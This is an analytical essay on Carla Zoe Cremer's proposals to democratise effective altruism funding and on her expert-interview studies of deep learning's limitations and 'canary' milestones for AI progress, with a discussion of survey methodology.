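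The most convincing objection came from David Manheim, who had spent much of the thread defending the paper against Halstead. He argued that democratic funding would make "hits based giving" impossible, which means backing many long shots in the hope that a few huge successes will make up for the failures. He also thought it was incompatible with finding neglected causes. A cause is neglected because few people care about it, so a majority vote is unlikely to find it. The objection doesn't apply to public approval of policy, because a failed policy experiment can hurt people who never agreed to it, while a failed research grant mostly wastes the donor's money.

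Cremer had nevertheless proposed, in a separate list of reforms, that EA make its funding decisions collectively within five years. *The EA community does not own its donors' money*, a forum post from January 2023, quotes the proposal. EA would first test different ways of deciding with small pots of money in a "safe cause area". She listed the proposal among the ideas she was "pretty sure about", and wanted someone to work on the options full time.

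The post's author objected that the money belongs to donors such as Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and, with Cari Tuna, the main funder of Open Philanthropy. If Moskovitz refused to hand over control, the community could only threaten to turn down his grants, which would risk many people's jobs and put off new donors. The author also thought Open Philanthropy's leaders would choose grants much better than a group picked by lottery, and asked who would count as a member of the "EA community".

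Moskovitz wrote in the comments that he had seriously considered Cremer's proposal but could not resolve who would count as a member. He had asked Justin Rosenstein, his co-founder at the software company Asana, whose later organisation favours choosing decision-makers by lot. Rosenstein thought a group like EA could not define its electorate well, except by using geography or the entire world population. Moskovitz thought a membership fee would not be enough protection against a hostile takeover, because the winners would control such large sums. He recalled that the Sierra Club, an American environmental group, had almost suffered one in 2015.

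Another commenter, Alexander, noted that the usual moral arguments for democracy don't favour giving the EA community a say. A further reply argued that if people deserve a say in decisions that affect them, Kenyans have a better claim to decide about mosquito nets in Kenya than EA members in Oxford or California do. This is a serious problem for Cremer's version of the reform, because moving power from a few donors to a few thousand EA members would hardly make the decisions representative of humanity.

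One commenter on *The EA community does not own its donors’ money* disagreed that only donors have a claim to the funds. The commenter argued that many people gave up lucrative careers to do direct work, trusting that others would earn the money and share control over it, and that these people therefore already morally own part of it. But the commenter wanted to allocate control according to people's past impact, which would be very unequal and so not democratic either.

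These objections are good reasons to reject the five-year goal, but they are much weaker against the small experiments, which need only one willing funder and threaten nobody's property. Moskovitz said he knew of no clear example of a democracy without a geographical base that worked well and did a lot of good. A trial with a small pot of money would be a cheap way to look for one. Commenters suggested letting members vote on grants that Open Philanthropy considered borderline, or comparing several voting systems and definitions of membership. Funders could also use regranting, giving many people separate budgets to distribute. Regranting avoids Manheim's problem because one enthusiast can support a project that the majority would reject, but for the same reason it is decentralised without being especially democratic.

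### The reform proposals after FTX

Cremer's forum post of December 2021 also made other demands, including more transparent funding decisions, more academic credibility and an end to treating so much information as too dangerous to share. One commenter found most of them too vague to assess. The commenter asked who would break up the big funders, given that they are private foundations, and argued that some information really is hazardous.

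FTX collapsed in November 2022 after misusing its customers' money. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of EA's largest donors. Cremer publicly called it annoying that this had to happen before people took institutional incentives seriously, and in early 2023 she made her case to a wider audience in the *Vox* essay *How effective altruists ignored risk*. On the forum, people accused her of using the scandal to get attention and doubted that her reforms would have prevented it.

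CarlaZoeC agreed that FTX did not prove her proposals right. She described them as standard protections against misconduct in large organisations rather than her own ideas, and said they were meant to reduce risk, not eliminate it. She thought that with better protection someone might have blown the whistle, and that with more transparency fewer people might have taken the money. She asked whether it was true that EA leaders had exchanged warnings about Bankman-Fried on Slack, and that several organisations had turned down FTX money without disclosing why. If so, people planning around FTX grants would have wanted to know.

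This is a reasonable case for sharing warnings, but a weaker one for the rest of the list. Whistleblower protection at EA charities would not have covered employees of the exchange, who were the people best placed to see the fraud. Decentralised funding wouldn't have helped much either, because having more people decide on grants doesn't prevent the money from being stolen. Cremer noted that FTX's charitable foundation had used regranting, which she thought was great, although she knew of no data on how well it had worked.

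Cremer answered the charge of vagueness by saying that each organisation would have to work out its own version, and that she had never said every procedure should be fully democratic. After meeting MacAskill, she had sent a second email with more concrete steps for collecting data and testing her claims about decentralised funding. She offered to advise on the project if his team hired someone to lead it. It's hard to blame her for not finishing a plan that nobody took up, but her critics couldn't evaluate details she hadn't yet worked out.

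She also denied that outsiders need a finished plan before they can criticise EA. EA claims to analyse risks on behalf of humanity, she wrote, so anyone may ask who gets to influence its funding and why. If she is EA's "moral patient", someone whose interests it says it serves, then she thinks EA should explain why its structures are more trustworthy than the alternatives. Funders could meet that demand by publishing their reasons and conflicts of interest, without giving anyone else a vote.

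## How much can interviews with experts show about deep learning?

Before *Democratising Risk*, Cremer had studied why AI experts disagree about the technology. For *Deep limitations* (2021), she interviewed 25 of them in 2019 and early 2020. Deep learning, the method behind today's leading AI systems, trains many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their internal connections to reduce errors. Cremer asked what kept it from reaching high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which she defined as a system that performs like an average adult on tests of the mental abilities needed for economically relevant work. No such tests existed, so the experts could decide for themselves which abilities mattered.

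Earlier researchers had asked experts to predict when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would arrive. In a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, the combined forecast of 352 machine learning researchers, 21% of those contacted, was a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years of 2016. Individual answers ranged from near-certainty within a decade to a 10% chance by the end of the century. Cremer asked experts for arguments instead, objecting that such numbers don't reveal anyone's reasons. She also pointed out that the respondents had no training in forecasting, and that machine learning researchers aren't the only experts on intelligence.

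### How Cremer chose and questioned the experts

Fifteen of the 25 interviewees worked in machine learning or other parts of computer science. The rest were three philosophers, two cognitive psychologists, two mathematicians, two computational neuroscientists and an engineer. Cremer looked for people who had given relevant talks, written relevant articles or worked for organisations that study or try to build advanced AI. She preferred those who were nearby or were already familiar with HLMI, and some interviewees recommended others. Most lived in London, Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area. By her own count, 23 of the 25 were white men. Several people declined to take part, all of them women.

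The interviews lasted 30 to 60 minutes. Cremer had a list of core questions but adapted them to each person's expertise. She asked what deep learning would never be able to do, whether image recognition shows that networks understand concepts, and why nobody could yet automate the discussion section of a scientific paper.

She then coded the answers, sorting what people said into categories. She listed every limitation anyone named and kept their wording, even where two terms might describe the same problem. After that she looked for themes that optimists and pessimists used to support opposite conclusions. Abstraction was one such theme, because pessimists said neural networks don't form abstract concepts and optimists said they do.

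The list came to 40 limitations, ranging from poor grammar to the lack of conscious perception. The second step produced five open questions:

- Do neural networks form abstract representations effectively?
- Does their ability to generalise justify optimism?
- Can they build compact causal models of the world, and do they need to?
- Will long-term planning emerge if the training environment is complex enough?
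- Does deep learning need to intervene in a complex, real environment, and can it?

Optimists expected a lot from more data and computing power, and thought new skills such as reasoning might emerge as networks grew. Pessimists thought essential insights were missing. One of them called the belief in continued success "blind faith unsupported by facts".

An optimist argued that the field is too uncertain to justify putting the chance of HLMI within ten years as low as 0.1%. Some plausible views of AI imply a 50% chance, and giving those views a combined weight of just 0.2% already yields 0.1%. Anyone who settles on 0.1% must therefore be at least 99.8% sure that the views are wrong. This is a good argument against extreme confidence, but it doesn't show how much weight the views deserve.

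### From limitations to warning signs

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Cremer and Jess Whittlestone of CSER propose a warning system based on the limitations. They look for milestones in AI research that could give early warning, as canaries did for coal miners by revealing bad air before it harmed people.

Experts name the milestones on the way to some event, such as HLMI, then draw a graph with an arrow from one milestone to another wherever progress on the first would help with the second. The canaries are the milestones with many outgoing arrows, along with any bottlenecks on the way to something important. Progress on a canary should be a sign to regulators that more is coming, and should give the public time to debate it.

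Their first example is election manipulation. Researchers would ask people who run online campaigns what limits them. Suppose the campaigners say that voters stop replying once they notice they are talking to a bot. Language researchers, developmental linguists and evolutionary biologists would then map the skills a more convincing bot needs. If many of those skills depended on recognising emotions in text, progress in that ability would be the warning sign.

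For HLMI, Cremer and Whittlestone took the milestones from the 25 interviews but drew the arrows themselves, so this was only an illustration of the method. They guessed, for instance, that a system needs abstract concepts before it can reason about things it can't observe, and needs that before it can reason about causes. They ended up with three candidate canaries:

- representations that separate a scene into parts and let the system attach symbols to them
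- flexible memory, meaning the ability to store knowledge, update it and use it again
- the ability to posit unobservable things, such as another person's intentions

They also name two ways the method could fail. One breakthrough might lead to the next so quickly that nobody has time to respond, and a good map of what AI still lacks could help developers build it. They accept the second risk because they expect the benefits of public deliberation to outweigh it.

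### Listing arguments and counting opinions

In a forum comment criticising *Deep limitations*, the essayist Gwern Branwen noted that the interviews predated GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and found some of the quotations already obsolete. Branwen also assumed that the pessimists would now say the same things more loudly, and accused them of passing off ordinary pessimism as intellectual seriousness.

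Branwen had a rival theory, the scaling hypothesis, that larger networks with more data will develop ever more sophisticated abilities. The Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research, summarises the reasoning. A network that learns to predict text starts with easy patterns, such as which letters are common, and moves on to words and grammar. Once it has exhausted those, it can improve only by learning about the things the text describes. If a sentence describes someone who had six eggs and found another fourteen, the network has to add to predict the total. Such skills each improve its average prediction only slightly, so they appear only when the network and the dataset are huge.

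Cremer replied that she wanted readers to engage with the position they didn't hold. She wrote that no expert's view rested on a few recent papers, so a year of progress would not clearly settle the question, and that both sides relied partly on beliefs nobody could yet test. That is a fair defence of publishing the arguments, but it also means that readers of the paper could not tell which arguments were good, and Cremer deliberately gave no verdict.

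Branwen objected to the date of the interviews and the attitude of the pessimists, not to interviewing as a method. A more general objection to studies of this kind is that 25 people, all questioned by one researcher, can't represent a field. How serious this objection is depends on whether the researcher wants to list arguments or count opinions.

Suppose Cremer had picked 25 experts at random, and 10% of the field held some view. The chance that none of the 25 held it would be 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 7%. So a small sample will usually include at least one person with any fairly common view, but it is much worse at showing how common that view is. If about half of the 25 held a view, the 95% margin of error would be about 20 percentage points either way, so the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 70%.

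Even the first figure is optimistic, because in an hour people don't mention everything they believe. If only half of those who held the view brought it up, the chance of missing it would rise to about 28%.

Cremer also didn't choose her interviewees at random, which weakens both figures. She deliberately included philosophers and neuroscientists, so she probably heard arguments that a random sample of AI researchers would have missed. But she could have missed a view common only in Beijing or Montreal, and interviewees who recommend one another may well think alike. The margin of error accounts only for chance variation in random sampling, so it can't correct for any of this. Cremer acknowledges the problem in the paper. She says that she wanted a variety of arguments, not a count of how many experts held each one, so anyone who cites the paper for what "most experts" think is misusing it.

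Cremer's own influence on the results is harder to measure. Asking what deep learning will never be able to do invites people to name limits, so it is unsurprising that all 25 did. She also did all the interviewing and coding, and a second coder might have grouped the answers differently. The earlier workshop version of the canaries paper suggests that such choices mattered. In that version, *Canaries in Technology Mines*, Cremer and Whittlestone list 34 limitations from the 25 interviews and pick two canaries. A year later, the same interviews yielded 40 limitations and three canaries. The workshop version won a best-paper award, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Publications* page, but the award doesn't show which list is better.

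Critics had already made many of the points the interviewees raised. *Deep Learning* (2018), a critique by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, repeats his complaint from five years earlier that deep learning had no good way to represent causes, acquire abstract ideas or draw logical inferences. Interviewees who name the same problems may have reached them independently or picked them up from critics like Marcus. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, although the arguments can still be good.

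A large survey measures expert opinion better than interviews do. In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 4 points, but these respondents chose to take part. They also answered before the results of 2026.

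*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 international experts using the Delphi method, in which participants answer separately, see how the group answered and can then revise their judgements. The study is about which risks deserve priority, so it can't replace the 2025 figure on scaling.

Large surveys also have a problem, because small changes in wording can change the answers a lot. Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in 2023 with 2,778 researchers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead, the 50% date was 2116.

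In the comments on *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee of the institute that ran a large forecasting tournament wrote that the team was surprised by how strongly the question's format affected the public's estimates of extinction risk. The employee thought experts were probably less affected, since most already had considered views. An interviewer can at least ask what a respondent understood by the question. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), which draws on 17 interviews with AI safety experts, uses interviews for ideas that are too vague or intuitive for a questionnaire.

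### How the limitations have fared

Later progress in deep learning tests the pessimists' expectation that more data and computing power would not be enough. It doesn't show that the experts were wrong in 2019, because most of the 40 limitations described what deep learning couldn't do at the time.

That expectation quickly proved wrong for language. Interviewees had named grammar, reading comprehension and answering open-ended questions about images, all of which current models handle well. Models can also draft the discussion section of a scientific paper, which Cremer had used as an example of a task nobody could automate.

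The most striking case is mathematical reasoning, which the workshop paper defines as the ability to develop and search for proofs and to follow logical deduction. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). This limitation, as the workshop paper defines it, no longer holds.

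A pessimist could still say that scale alone didn't produce this progress, because developers have also added new training methods since 2019, especially reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Whether these methods count as a missing insight or as more deep learning depends on how one defines deep learning. Cremer's interviewees disagreed about the definition, and she warned that it would change. But the optimists were much closer to the truth about how far the general approach could go in practice.

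The pessimists' predictions held up better for tasks without a clear measure of success. One had said that deep learning works well for fairly well-defined tasks with plenty of labelled data, which "doesn't describe many tasks we care about". Others said it was hard to choose the right metric for a complex task, or to work in environments where feedback is slow and rewards are unclear. In November 2026 Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, described a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The difficulties raised in the interviews help to explain this gap, since a computer can check millions of attempted proofs and reward the correct ones but can't reliably grade business strategies in the same way.

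Deep learning's inability to learn efficiently from small amounts of data is another limitation that has lasted. Language models train on trillions of words, while a child learns to talk from perhaps tens of millions. Nobody can tell whether conscious perception is still a limitation, because there is no accepted test for it.

The canaries are also hard to score. Cremer and Whittlestone suggested that symbol-like representations underpin both grammar and mathematical reasoning. Models now have both skills, but the two papers don't say how to measure the representations, so nobody can tell whether they appeared before the skills did. A model that looks things up in its own notes has some flexible memory, but the papers don't say how much would count as success. An arrow on the map means only that progress on one milestone makes progress on another more likely, so milestones arriving in an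 unexpected order wouldn't refute it.

### Do the interviews conflict with Cremer's criticism of risk estimates?

Cremer and Kemp ask how researchers can avoid "baking their subjective assumptions into risk analyses". This concern doesn't rule out Cremer's use of expert judgement in *Deep limitations*, though the two may seem inconsistent. She asked the experts for no probabilities and published their reasons so that readers could assess them. Someone who distrusts a 10% estimate of extinction can still want to know why an expert gave it.

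The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* makes a similar distinction. It accepts forecasting as an academic activity but criticises the use of such forecasts to justify costly public policy, such as restrictions on releasing AI models openly. A forecaster can try to convince a sceptic by induction, deduction or subjective judgement, and the essay examines whether any of these justifies the figures that people cite in policy debates.

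Leaving experts out wouldn't remove subjectivity either. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, reviewed 67 numerical claims about existential hazards. Two estimated the risk of a pandemic from gain-of-function research on influenza. Both used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, but their results differed by a factor of more than ten million because the researchers chose different inputs. Beard and colleagues found no single best method, but wanted the field to make more use of Delphi studies and other structured ways of consulting experts.

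*Artificial Canaries* is harder to reconcile with Cremer's criticism. She and Whittlestone warn against relying too heavily on surveys of AI experts, partly because the respondents have no training in forecasting. They want interviewers to ask about what experts know from their daily work, such as the flaws of current methods. That makes sense for the first step. But in the second step, experts have to judge how one future breakthrough would affect another, which is also a forecast and falls outside their daily work. Leaving out the numbers avoids what Cremer and Whittlestone call "a false sense of certainty", but it doesn't make the arrows between breakthroughs any more reliable.

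They defend the method by arguing that if nobody consults experts in a structured way, policymakers will either not plan ahead or rely on the hunches of individual scholars, which are probably wrong more often. This is a sensible argument, but researchers who estimate the probability of extinction can defend their own work the same way. Cremer can still object to estimates with hidden assumptions or unjustified precision, but not to subjective judgement as such.

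Cremer and Whittlestone accept that only a trial can show how accurate their method is. They propose to run it, track its predictions and see whether AI research confirms them. For that test to work, the experts would have to say in advance what counts as reaching each milestone and roughly how soon the next ones should follow. This would bring back some of the numbers that Cremer left out of her interviews.
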